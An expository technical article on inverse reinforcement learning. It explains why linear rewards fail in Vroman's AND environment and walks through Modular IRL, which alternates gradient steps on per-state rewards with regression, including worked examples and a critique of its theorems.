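# Recovering nonlinear reward functions by alternating reward updates with regression

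## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and where linear rewards fail

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, and an algorithm finds the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. For many tasks, nobody can write that function down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they could not confidently state how much weight to give each factor. IRL instead starts from recordings of someone who does the task well. Its uses include teaching a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an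 expert pilot's flights and predicting taxi routes (Arora and Doshi, 2021, *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*).

Most early IRL methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known properties of the situation. Vroman's doctoral thesis, *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2014), surveys literature in which this assumption is very common. It is often harmless, because a rough linear reward can still produce the right behaviour. In some environments, though, no weighted sum can, and the learner has to infer a nonlinear reward function from behaviour alone.

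### States, demonstrations and likelihood

The usual model of a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities T(s, a, s′) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s) for each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. In IRL, the learner is given everything in the MDP except r.

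State features are numbers that describe a state. For Vroman's example of a car on a road, they could be the car's speed, remaining fuel and lane, and the speeds and positions of nearby cars. Here φ(s) is the list of all features of state s, and φⱼ(s) is one of them. Demonstrations are recorded sequences of states and actions, and researchers call whoever produced them the expert.

To get from demonstrations to a reward, the learner needs a model of how rewards lead to actions. Most IRL algorithms use one of three such models, according to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023): perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and the maximisation of causal entropy. Perfect optimality is brittle, since a single mistake by the expert contradicts the very reward the expert is pursuing. Vroman uses the Boltzmann model. Let Q(s, a) be the discounted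 return that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and V(s) the expected return from state s onwards. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

and the Boltzmann policy picks each action with probability

π(s, a) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ(s, a′)).

The parameter β sets how strongly the agent prefers better actions. The agent chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always takes the best action when β is large. If two actions have returns that differ by 1 and β = 2, the agent chooses the better one with probability 88%. Psychologists have used the same formula to model human choice since the 1950s.

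A candidate reward now assigns a probability to everything the expert did. The log-likelihood of the demonstrations D is

L = Σ log π(s, a), summed over all state-action pairs in D.

The full probability of a recorded sequence also includes the transition probabilities and the probability of its starting state, but these do not depend on the reward, so they do not affect comparisons between rewards. Computing L for a candidate reward requires a forward solve, in which the learner works out the policy that the reward implies.

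### Why recover a reward instead of copying actions

A learner can also imitate the expert more directly, by training an ordinary classifier with each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct output. Sammut and colleagues did this in 1992 with human pilots in a flight simulator, growing decision trees that map the simulator's state to the controls. Vroman objects that such methods copy the demonstrator and offer no guidance in parts of the state space that the demonstrator never visited. Abbeel and Ng make the same point about highway driving, where the traffic is different on every trip and a driver who repeated yesterday's manoeuvres would crash.

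A reward also stays useful after changes to the environment that ruin a policy. Arora and Doshi argue that if the noise in the transitions changes slightly, the old policy may become unusable with no simple fix, but the learner can keep the reward and solve the MDP again. The underlying idea is that the reward is the most succinct and transferable definition of a task. Abbeel and Ng write that the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes this idea, and nobody has derived it.

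The argument from transfer also needs the reward to be a function of features. A reward table with one free number per state has the same weakness as copied actions, because the demonstrations give little information about states the expert never visited. Vroman raises this objection to earlier methods that take the gradient with respect to each state's reward separately. If the reward is a function of features, what the learner finds out about puddles in one corner of a map applies to puddles everywhere.

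### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

IRL never has a unique answer. Suppose that the reward has the same value c in every state. Every policy then earns c/(1 − γ), every policy is optimal, and so the expert's is too. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made this degeneracy the key issue of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), in which they characterised the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* restates their condition. Label the expert's action in each state a₁, let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under that action and Pₐ the matrix under any other action a, and write the reward table as a vector R. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every a,

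(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every entry.

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the value of each state under the expert's policy, so the condition rules out any one-step deviation that leads to better states on average. The condition is linear in R, so doubling a solution or adding two solutions gives another solution, and a reward of zero in every state always satisfies it.

Potential shaping is a less obvious ambiguity. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function over states. Along a run of states, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. The value of every action in that state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of actions does not change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that potential shaping combined with positive rescaling of the reward corresponds exactly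 to the affine transformations of the return, which multiply it by a positive number and add a constant.

The Boltzmann likelihood removes some of this freedom. Under a constant reward all actions are equally probable, so with four actions available each recorded choice has a probability of only 1/4, and a reward that favours what the expert did will score higher. The freedom to add a constant or a shaping term remains, because neither changes the differences between actions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) makes the point precise for a close relative of the Boltzmann policy, in which the agent receives a bonus of weight λ for keeping its choices random. Choose any function v over states whatsoever. There is then exactly one reward for which v is the value function and the observed policy is optimal:

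r(s, a) = λ log π(s, a) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) v(s′).

Even with unlimited demonstrations, a policy is thus consistent with as many rewards as there are functions over states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result from finite MDPs to much more general state and action spaces. There, the reward is determined up to potential shaping and changes in places that the optimal policy reaches with probability zero. Data from agents with different discount factors or transition probabilities can reduce this ambiguity, and the 2021 paper gives conditions under which such data determine the reward up to a constant.

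These theorems concern rewards that may depend on the action. Rewards that depend only on the state are less ambiguous, because a shaping term usually varies with the action and so can't be written as a state reward. Some ambiguity remains, for example in states that offer only one action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the common response as adding constraints or assumptions until the data determine a single reward. The most popular such assumption is that the reward is linear in the features.

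### Maximum likelihood with a linear reward

The linear assumption is r(s) = w·φ(s): each feature has a weight, and the reward of a state is the weighted sum of its features. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, combined it with the Boltzmann likelihood in an algorithm that they named maximum likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, or MLIRL. It starts from arbitrary weights and repeats three operations:

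1. Solve the MDP under the current weights for Q, V and the Boltzmann policy, by a fixed number of rounds of value iteration, a procedure that updates the value of each state from the values of its successors.
2. Compute the gradient of the log-likelihood L with respect to the weights.
3. Move the weights a small step α in that direction: w ← w + α∇L.

The gradient comes out of the same rounds of value iteration as the policy. Differentiating the equation for Q gives

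∂Q(s, a)/∂wⱼ = φⱼ(s) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) ∂V(s′)/∂wⱼ,

so each round passes derivatives back from later states to earlier ones, along with the values. For the policy, Vroman's expressions simplify to

∂ log π(s, a)/∂wⱼ = β [∂Q(s, a)/∂wⱼ − Σₐ′ π(s, a′) ∂Q(s, a′)/∂wⱼ].

The bracket compares the expert's action with the average action under the current policy. If raising a feature's weight would increase the value of the expert's action more than that of the average action, the weight goes up. Here V(s) is the average of Q under the Boltzmann policy, whereas standard value iteration uses the maximum. In 2011, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did not know whether value iteration with this average converges if it runs indefinitely, but the result is well defined for a fixed number of rounds (they used 100).

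A small example from the same paper shows how maximising likelihood favours some explanations of behaviour over others. An expert crosses a 5×5 grid from a start cell to a goal along a shortest path that happens to avoid all the puddles. The features are ground, puddle and goal. A reward for the goal alone would explain the path as one of many shortest routes. MLIRL also gives puddles a lower weight than ground, because this makes the dry route more probable than the wet alternatives, and the single demonstration then has a probability of 0.1662. One path is not enough to establish whether the expert was avoiding the puddles on purpose.

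MLIRL performs well when the true reward is linear in the features. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested it on a 16×16 grid divided into 16 square blocks, with one feature per block, and they defined the true reward as a random weighted sum of those features. Given 30 or more demonstrations, MLIRL obtained more reward than the six other methods, though the averages cover only five repetitions.

### The "AND" environment

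Vroman then built a small MDP in which the linear form fails. It has ten states and two features, red and striped, and a state can have either, both or neither. The expert's reward is 1 in states that are both red and striped and 0 everywhere else. In the starting state, S0, the agent can go right, up, left or down, and every other state has a single action. An action succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise returns the agent to S0.

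Suppose a linear learner gives weight x to red and weight y to striped. The returns Vroman lists for the four actions leave out the 10% slips and show which features the agent meets along each route.

| Action at S0 | States that follow, repeating | Return under a linear reward | At γ = 0.9 | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | red, striped | (γx + γ²y)/(1 − γ²) | 4.74x + 4.26y | 0 |
| Up | striped, red | (γy + γ²x)/(1 − γ²) | 4.26x + 4.74y | 0 |
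| Left | neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Down | neither, neither, both | γ³(x + y)/(1 − γ³) | 2.69x + 2.69y | 2.69 |

Down is the only route that ever gives the expert a reward. To prefer down, a linear learner must value it above each of the other three actions. At γ = 0.9, the thesis writes these conditions as y < −1.3011x, y < 0.09x and y > −x, and notes that no pair of weights satisfies all three. The second inequality is a misprint. The table's formulas give y < −0.77x for the comparison with up, but the conclusion still holds with this correction.

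A shorter proof, which is not in the thesis, shows that no linear reward makes down the only best action. If x + y is zero or negative, down returns zero or less, so left is at least as good. If x + y is positive, right and up return 4.5(x + y) on average, against 2.69(x + y) for down, so at least one of them beats it. This average exceeds the return for down whenever 1 + γ > γ², so the result holds for every discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Putting the slips back in changes the two coefficients to 4.05 and 2.15 (if S0 itself is neither red nor striped), but the argument still holds. Adding a constant to the linear reward does not change the result, since it shifts all four returns equally.

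Under a weighted sum, a red striped state is worth exactly the value of red plus the value of striped. The routes to the right and upwards pass through red and striped states separately, and more often, so any weights that make the goal attractive make those routes even more attractive.

Maximum likelihood cannot rescue the linear reward here. If the expert goes down every time, the best that any weights can do, again leaving out the slips, is to give down a probability of 25.2%. A reward of zero everywhere already gives it 25%. (This figure too is a calculation from Vroman's returns and does not appear in the thesis.)

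Methods with a different objective have the same problem. Abbeel and Ng look for a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations, meaning the expected discounted total of each feature. When the reward is linear, two policies with the same totals earn the same reward, so a match guarantees performance as good as the expert's. In the AND environment, the expert collects 2.69 of red and 2.69 of striped. An agent that goes right 30% of the time, up 30% and left 40% collects almost exactly the same totals but never reaches a rewarding state. For rewards that are not quite linear, Abbeel and Ng guarantee that the loss is at most proportional to the largest gap between the true reward and a linear one. But every weighted sum of red and striped differs from the AND reward by at least 1/3 in some state, and a gap of that size, added up over a long run of states, makes the bound too loose to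 rule out the learner earning no reward at all.

Vroman designed this MDP to defeat linear methods, so it is not evidence of how often they fail in practice. She says that the best linear fit is adequate in many problems with nonlinear rewards. But linear methods fail here because of an ordinary kind of interaction, in which two properties are valuable only together, like a key and the lock it fits.

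### Better features or a nonlinear function

One remedy is to keep the linear method and improve the features. With a third feature that equals 1 when a state is both red and striped, the AND reward becomes linear again, with weight 1 on the new feature and 0 on the old ones. But the designer has to know in advance that this combination matters, and the number of candidates grows fast. Sixteen yes-or-no features have 65,536 combinations. A designer could give each combination its own indicator, a feature that is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, but then nothing the learner found out about one combination would apply to any other. In the extreme case, every entry of the reward table has its own indicator. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) points out that the linear formula then lets each entry's reward vary independently, so the method can no longer generalise.

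The alternative is to keep the given features and let the reward be a nonlinear function of them. The likelihood allows this. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the ability to replace the linear reward with a general nonlinear one as an advantage of the maximum likelihood view in the closely related causal entropy model. The natural tool is regression, which fits a function to examples of inputs with numerical outputs. Each regression method searches a particular hypothesis class, the set of functions it can output. For linear regression, this is the set of all weighted sums of the features. For a regression tree, which tests the features in sequence and outputs one number for each path through the tests, it is the set of all trees up to some size. A tree with two tests (is the state red, and if so, is it striped?) represents the AND reward exactly.

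However, regression needs target values, and demonstrations contain only states and actions. In the AND environment, they do not even show which state on the downward route is rewarded, since a reward table that rewards one of the two plain states explains the choice of down as well as the true table does. Restricting the reward to a function of red and striped can resolve this ambiguity. Such a function must give every plain state the same reward, c. The left route has only plain states, so it would return 9c, against 6.3c for down, and the expert would have gone left. Vroman's algorithm, Modular IRL, produces the missing targets with a gradient step on the reward of each state, then fits a regression model to them. In her tests on this MDP, regression trees, neural networks and Gaussian processes all learned to go down.

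## Modular IRL: a gradient step on rewards, then a regression

Vroman designed Modular IRL to separate two tasks that earlier algorithms combined. One is to infer from behaviour how rewarding each state is. The other is to learn how reward depends on the features, which is a regression problem. MLIRL does both at once when it updates its weights, so anyone who wants another form of reward function has to derive new gradients and write a new algorithm. Vroman argues that this has effectively cut IRL off from advances in the rest of machine learning.

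The two tasks in Modular IRL share only a list that gives each state's features and a proposed reward. Any program that fits a function to such a list can do the regression, without access to the MDP or the demonstrations. The function doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be a regression tree. An update like MLIRL's needs the derivative of the likelihood with respect to every parameter of the reward function, and a tree's choice of which feature to test has no derivative. Vroman used off-the-shelf regression routines from Weka, a machine learning library.

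### One iteration, step by step

The algorithm takes the MDP without its reward, the features φ(s) of every state, the demonstrations and a regression method. The user also chooses the number of iterations N, the number K of rounds of value iteration, and the step size α. The reward function h starts at zero everywhere. Vroman notes that another starting function would also work, but it might rank the states in the wrong order and so take more iterations to correct. Each iteration has seven steps:

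1. Read a reward table off the current function: r(s) = h(φ(s)) for every state s.
2. Run K rounds of value iteration on this table to get Q and the Boltzmann policy π.
3. Compute L, the log-likelihood of the demonstrations under π.
4. Compute the derivative of L with respect to the reward of each state.
5. Take one gradient step: r′(s) = r(s) + α ∂L/∂r(s).
6. Label each state's features with its new reward, which gives one training pair (φ(s), r′(s)) per state.
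7. Fit the regression to these pairs, and replace h with the result.

Steps 2 to 5 are the reward step, which changes the rewards to explain the demonstrations better, and steps 6 and 7 are the fitting step. (A more detailed listing in the thesis adds the gradient to the previous iteration's table instead of the current one, evidently an indexing error.) The update uses the gradient of L but not its value, so the algorithm doesn't check whether an iteration has raised the likelihood. After N iterations it returns the last function, even if an earlier one was better.

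Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) used an earlier version of the reward step, without features, in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. To choose which states to ask the expert about next, they ran gradient ascent on a table in which the reward for each state and action was a free parameter, and they kept this table between iterations. Modular IRL keeps its table for only one iteration. The next iteration starts from the outputs of h, so any part of the proposed rewards that the regression couldn't represent is lost.

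The training set contains one example per state, however many demonstrations there are, so more demonstrations make the labels more accurate but don't add examples. The set also includes states that have no bearing on anything the expert did. The gradient is zero for these states, so their labels are the old rewards, which keep the new fit close to the old function.

### Carrying derivatives through value iteration

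The difficult step is the fourth. The reward of a state affects the likelihood through the returns of all the actions that might lead there, so the algorithm has to differentiate the whole of value iteration. Write r(j) for the reward of one particular state j, and let 1[s = j] equal 1 when s is that state and 0 otherwise. The recursion starts from

V₀(s) = r(s) and ∂V₀(s)/∂r(j) = 1[s = j].

Each round i from 1 to K computes the returns Qᵢ from the previous values Vᵢ₋₁, then the Boltzmann policy πᵢ and the average return Vᵢ, as in MLIRL. It updates the derivatives alongside them:

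∂Qᵢ(s, a)/∂r(j) = 1[s = j] + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) ∂Vᵢ₋₁(s′)/∂r(j)

∂Vᵢ(s)/∂r(j) = Σₐ πᵢ(s, a) [1 + β(Qᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s))] ∂Qᵢ(s, a)/∂r(j)

The last line condenses several of Vroman's formulas into one. If n(s, a) is the number of times the expert took action a in state s, the gradient after K rounds is

∂L/∂r(j) = β Σₛ,ₐ n(s, a) [∂Q_K(s, a)/∂r(j) − Σ_b π_K(s, b) ∂Q_K(s, b)/∂r(j)].

These are the MLIRL recursions with one indicator feature per state. Derivatives propagate back one step per round, so a state more than K steps beyond every demonstrated state gets no gradient.

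The factor 1 + β(Qᵢ − Vᵢ) appears because changing the reward also changes the policy. With β = 2 and two actions with returns of 0 and 2, the Boltzmann policy picks the worse action 1.8% of the time. In the derivative, the worse action has a weight of −0.053 and the better one has a weight of 1.053. Slightly improving the worse action therefore lowers the value of the state, because the agent then picks that action more often.

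This property can cause trouble when value iteration runs for long. In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) give a two-state MDP where value iteration with the Boltzmann average has two fixed points for a range of β, so the result can depend on the starting values. They propose a different average, mellowmax, which gives every action a positive weight in the derivative, and prove that value iteration with it converges to a single fixed point. Vroman's thesis, which Littman supervised, had left the question of convergence open.

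Modular IRL avoids the problem by always starting at V₀ = r and stopping after K rounds. This makes K part of the model of the expert, since changing K can change the likelihood of the same demonstrations. The Boltzmann average also keeps the values away from the optimal ones, even after many rounds. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (2019) proves that the eventual gap is at most log|A|/(β(1 − γ)), where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions, β = 2 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 6.9, while rewards between 0 and 1 give values of at most 10. A larger β reduces the gap.

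The derivative is simpler if V is the maximum over actions instead of the average. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, prove that the derivative then satisfies an equation of the same form as the value of a fixed policy does. To find how the optimal returns respond to the reward of state j, the learner sets the reward to 1 in state j and 0 everywhere else, then computes the current best policy's expected return. The result, which is the expected discounted number of visits to j, is valid for almost all rewards. The exceptions are rewards for which two actions tie for best and a tiny change switches the policy.

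Lopes and colleagues use this reasoning to ignore how the best policy depends on the reward. *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) stays closer to Vroman's recursion. It replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation and updates the derivatives repeatedly until they change by less than a threshold.

### What the derivatives cost

Vroman gives no operation counts, but they can be derived from the recursions. With |S| states and |A| actions, a round of value iteration computes |S||A| returns, each a sum over up to |S| successor states, which takes |S|²|A| multiplications. Computing the derivatives repeats this work for each of the |S| rewards, so the reward step takes about K|S|³|A| multiplications per iteration. For an 8×8 grid with four actions and K = 15, this is 15.7 million, compared with 3.9 million for MLIRL with 16 features.

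In most grids an action can lead to only a few states. If it can lead to at most b, the number of multiplications falls to about K|S|²|A|b, or roughly a million in this example with b = 4. That number still grows with the square of the number of states, and the algorithm has to store |S|²|A| derivatives, which comes to 400 million for a problem with 10,000 states and four actions.

An implementation could avoid this table by using reverse-mode differentiation, the technique that computes gradients in neural networks. Because L is a single number, one backward pass through the K rounds can find its derivative with respect to every reward. This would take a small multiple of the forward solve's computation, plus memory to store each round's returns.

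Derivatives that take less computation can work well when the reward is linear. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares three ways to compute them on a sailing task, using the maximum over actions. Running 100 iterations took 332 seconds when solving the equation of Neu and Szepesvári by repeated updates, 53 seconds with a formula that uses a matrix inverse, and 35 seconds with a single update. The maximum likelihood learner matched the expert's return of −11.76 in all three cases. For a given best policy, the repeated updates and the matrix formula solve the same linear equation, so their agreement is unsurprising, although the paper treats the matrix formula as an approximation.

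The single update's success is more informative, but it may not carry over to Modular IRL. A short look ahead can provide useful information about a weight that many states share. But with a separate reward per state, a single update would give no gradient to any state more than one step beyond the demonstrations.

### Two exits and ten demonstrations

A small example, which is not in the thesis, illustrates the reward step. An agent starts in a state with two exits, A and B. Each exit has its own reward and ends the run. Let β = 2 and γ = 0.9, and suppose 8 of 10 demonstrations take A. Assume for now that the regression returns its labels exactly.

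The return of going to A is the reward of the starting state plus 0.9 times the reward of A, and likewise for B. The reward of the starting state adds the same amount to both returns, so its gradient is zero. For A, the general formula reduces to

∂L/∂r(A) = βγ(8 − 10π(A)) = 1.8(8 − 10π(A)),

and the gradient for B is the negative of this. The bracket is the number of times the expert chose A minus the number that the current policy would lead one to expect. All rewards start at zero, so π(A) = 0.5 and the first gradient is 5.4 for A and −5.4 for B. With α = 0.1, the iterations go as follows.

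| After iteration | Reward of A | Reward of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.540 | −0.540 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 0.405 | −0.405 | 81.1% |
| 3 | 0.385 | −0.385 | 80.0% |

The first step overshoots and the second corrects most of the error. The process converges when the policy chooses A 80% of the time, which requires a reward difference of (ln 4)/1.8 = 0.77. Adding a constant to both rewards would not change the policy, so the two values end up symmetric around zero only because they started there.

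Even in a problem this small, the rewards never settle if α is above about 0.19, because each correction overshoots by more than the original error. The limit depends on the amount of data because L is a sum over demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations in the same proportions, every gradient is ten times as large at the same rewards, and the limit falls to about 0.019. A user who collects more data therefore has to reduce α or divide the gradient by the number of demonstrations.

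If all ten demonstrations took A, there would be no finite solution. A larger difference in reward would always make the demonstrations more likely, so the rewards would keep growing, more and more slowly, until the algorithm finished its N iterations. The size of the learned rewards would depend partly on the user's choice of N.

Suppose that A leads to another state, C, before the run ends. At the first iteration, the gradient is 5.4 for A and 0.9 × 5.4 = 4.86 for C. The reward step raises both rewards, but A's more because A is nearer, even if the expert wanted to reach C. Only the fitting step can correct this, by combining evidence from states with the same features.

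### Fitting the proposed rewards

The fitting step can also undo the reward step. If exits A and B had identical features, every function of the features would give them the same reward. A least-squares fit to the labels 0.54 and −0.54 would return 0 for both, so the second iteration would start from the same rewards as the first.

More often, the regression keeps part of the proposal. Take four states with two yes-or-no features, one state for each combination, and suppose that the reward step proposes a reward of 0.1 for the state with both features and 0 for the others. This is a small version of the AND reward. The table compares an ordinary least-squares fit, which has a weight for each feature and a constant term, with a regression tree that makes two splits. (These figures are also a calculation for illustration, not one of Vroman's experiments.)

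| Features | Proposed reward | Least squares | Two-split tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | −0.025 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.1 |

Least squares gives each feature a weight of 0.05 and sets the constant to −0.025. The state with both features gets three quarters of its label, and the states with one feature get 0.025 instead of 0. If the reward step made the same change ten times, the linear rewards would grow to −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. The error grows in proportion to the rewards, so further iterations don't remove it. The tree fits every label exactly, and after the same ten changes its rewards would be 0, 0, 0 and 1.

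In practice, the reward updates would change between iterations because each gradient would be computed from the fitted rewards. Where the linear function had made the wrong route attractive, the next update would adjust the rewards to make that route less attractive. Vroman describes the procedure as a kind of projected gradient algorithm in which regression replaces projection onto the allowed functions.

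A tree can fail here too if its safeguards against overfitting are too strict. Many regression methods include such safeguards, such as pruning branches that rest on few examples. With four examples, a pruned tree may consist of a single leaf that returns the average label, 0.025, in every state. A constant reward leaves the agent choosing at random, as it did at the start, so the next gradient is the same as the first. The reward step again adds 0.1 to the last state's reward, the tree again replaces every label with the average, and the loop never makes progress.

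Vroman ran into this problem with small state spaces. She explains that a regression method can return the same function after every gradient step if it has too little data to rule out chance as the cause of differences between labels. The labels in Modular IRL come from an exact calculation, so they don't vary by chance as such methods assume, and a small difference may be the first of many steps in the same direction. Extra demonstrations would not fix this, since the number of examples stays at |S|, but a larger step size or weaker pruning might.

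### The gradient at the expert's reward

Vroman proves two theorems about the algorithm. Theorem 1 is that the expected gradient is zero at the expert's policy, that is, the Boltzmann policy for the expert's true reward.

The proof uses a policy's occupancy measure x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. Vroman assumes that each demonstration continues after every step with probability γ, so with γ = 0.9 it lasts 10 steps on average. Counting from 0, a demonstration reaches step t with probability γ^t, which is also the discount applied to that step. The average number of times that (s, a) appears per demonstration therefore estimates x(s, a) without further discounting.

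With m demonstrations from the expert's policy π\*, the expected count of (s, a) is m x\*(s) π\*(s, a), where x\*(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s. Putting these expected counts into the gradient gives

∂L/∂r(j) = m Σₛ x\*(s) Σₐ [π\*(s, a)/π(s, a)] ∂π(s, a)/∂r(j).

If the learner's policy π equals π\*, the ratio is 1. The inner sum is then the derivative of the total probability of all actions in state s. That total is always 1, so its derivative is zero, and so is the whole gradient.

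The theorem is an instance of a general property of maximum likelihood, that the expected gradient is zero at the true parameters. It shows that the reward step has no systematic tendency to move away from the true reward. However, it holds only for expected counts, and a real sample usually gives a nonzero gradient at the true reward. In the two-exit example, suppose the expert chooses A with probability 0.8 but takes it only 7 times out of 10. At the true reward, the gradient for A is then 1.8(7 − 8) = −1.8, so the algorithm moves away from that reward. The theorem also requires the expert to follow the same model as the learner, with the same β and K.

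Every reward that produces the expert's policy has a zero expected gradient, since the proof requires only that the two policies are equal. The theorem also does not rule out other points with zero gradient, such as local maxima where the policy is wrong. Vroman acknowledges that the algorithm could get stuck in one, but she saw no sign of this in her experiments. She suggests that this was because the test problems were small.

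Proofs that gradient ascent converges to a point with zero gradient commonly rely on a bound on how fast the gradient changes. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) proves, for a related Boltzmann model, that the gradient changes by at most a constant times the change in the reward's parameters. Vroman proves no such bound for her recursions. Even with one, a convergence proof would have to account for the regression, which can change the rewards between gradient steps.

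Theorem 1 leaves out the fitting step. Suppose the learner has found the true reward and the gradient is zero. The labels are then the true rewards, and the reward estimate stays the same only if the regression reproduces them. The regression can't do so if the hypothesis class doesn't contain the true reward function. Even if the class does contain it, a method such as ridge regression, which shrinks the weights towards zero, would return a different function.

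### A bound on the number of demonstrations

Theorem 2 concerns the amount of data. Vroman claims that the learned policy earns at least as much as the expert's policy, minus ε, if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ [9|S||A| / (2(1 − γ)²ε²)] log(2|S||A|/δ).

Here δ is the accepted probability of failure. The thesis prints the fraction inside the logarithm upside down, which makes the right-hand side negative and implies that zero demonstrations would be enough. The version above follows from the proof. For 64 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, it requires about 1.06 million demonstrations, or more than 10 million recorded actions. The largest training set in Vroman's hardest test had 3,125 demonstrations.

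The proof begins with the estimates of the expert's occupancy measures. Each measure lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average of m independent, bounded measurements is far from its expected value. Vroman applies it to each of the |S||A| state-action pairs and adds up the failure probabilities. If m meets the bound, then with probability at least 1 − δ every estimate is within ε/(3√(|S||A|)) of its true value, so the vector of estimates is within Euclidean distance ε/3 of the true vector.

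This part needs a small repair. Hoeffding's inequality requires each measurement to stay within the range, but the algorithm's plain counts don't, because a demonstration that happens to run long can visit the same state any number of times. Discounted counts from demonstrations that don't stop at random would satisfy the condition.

The more serious gap is that the second part of the proof assumes, without proving it, that the learned policy's occupancy measures are similar to the expert's. The value of a policy is the sum of R(s, a) x(s, a) over all state-action pairs, where R is the true reward, so two policies with similar occupancy measures have similar values. Vroman uses this to compare the learned policy with the expert's, but the first part of the proof only shows that the data give a good estimate of the expert's occupancy measures.

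Vroman bases the analysis on that of Abbeel and Ng, whose algorithm explicitly searches for a policy that matches the expert's feature totals. Modular IRL instead maximises a likelihood, one regression at a time, so the proof would need a separate argument that this also matches those totals.

No such argument can work for every regression method. The hypothesis class doesn't appear in the bound, so the theorem would have to hold for linear regression in the AND environment. There, no linear reward makes the learner go down much more than a quarter of the time, while an expert with β = 2 goes down about three quarters of the time. Both calculated figures include the 10% slips. Extra demonstrations don't close this gap, so for a small enough ε the theorem is false unless it also assumes that the hypothesis class is suitable and that the optimisation succeeds.

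Even with those assumptions, the proof gives a weaker guarantee than the theorem states. If every occupancy measure of the learned policy is within ε of the expert's and rewards are never negative, the proof bounds the loss in value by ε times the sum of R(s, a) over all state-action pairs. In the example with 64 states and 4 actions, a reward of 1 in a single state counts in four pairs, so the bound is 4 instead of 1. Lowering the bound to 1 would require an ε of 0.25 and 16 times as many demonstrations, about 17 million. If every state had a reward of 1, the bound would be 256, although no policy in that MDP can earn more than 10.

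## Modular IRL tested with trees, neural networks and Gaussian processes

Neither theorem shows that Modular IRL finds a good reward function, so the evidence that it does comes from four experiments in Vroman's thesis. They cover linear and polynomial regression, regression trees, neural networks and Gaussian processes, all from the Weka library. In each experiment, Vroman generated demonstrations from a known reward, ran the learner, and simulated 10,000 runs of the policy that the learned reward implies. The score is the average true reward collected in those runs, so a learner can score perfectly with a reward function that differs from the expert's, as long as it leads to the same behaviour.

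### What each regressor assumes

A regression tree represents the reward as constant within blocks of feature space. Each test compares one feature with a threshold, so the sides of every block run parallel to the feature axes. The tree approximates a reward that rises steadily with speed as a series of steps, and a reward that depends on whether one feature exceeds another requires many small blocks along the diagonal.

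Tree learners usually choose one test at a time, picking the one that most reduces the variance of the labels. This can fail when features matter only in combination. Suppose the reward is 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise, and the four combinations are equally common. Whichever feature the tree tests first, the average label is 1/2 on both sides. The first test therefore doesn't reduce the variance, and the learner may stop there.

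A Gaussian process assumes that similar states have similar rewards. The user supplies a kernel, a function that takes the features of two states and returns how closely their rewards should vary together. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(ξ/2)‖x − x′‖²),

where σ sets the typical size of the rewards and ξ sets how quickly the link weakens with distance. The predicted reward of a new state is a weighted sum of known rewards, with weights that depend on the kernel. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, point out that such predictions depend on how well the features represent the states, because the method treats closeness in the features as evidence of similar rewards.

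Much of the modelling effort therefore goes into the kernel. For a lunar landing game and a driving simulator, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a kernel with a separate length scale for each feature, so that irrelevant features can count for less. For Atari games, it combines several measures of similarity between screen images with a kernel over hand-specified properties of the actions, such as the direction of movement and whether the agent fires. Kernel models include linear ones as a special case, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) shows this by embedding its linear reward model in a kernel model.

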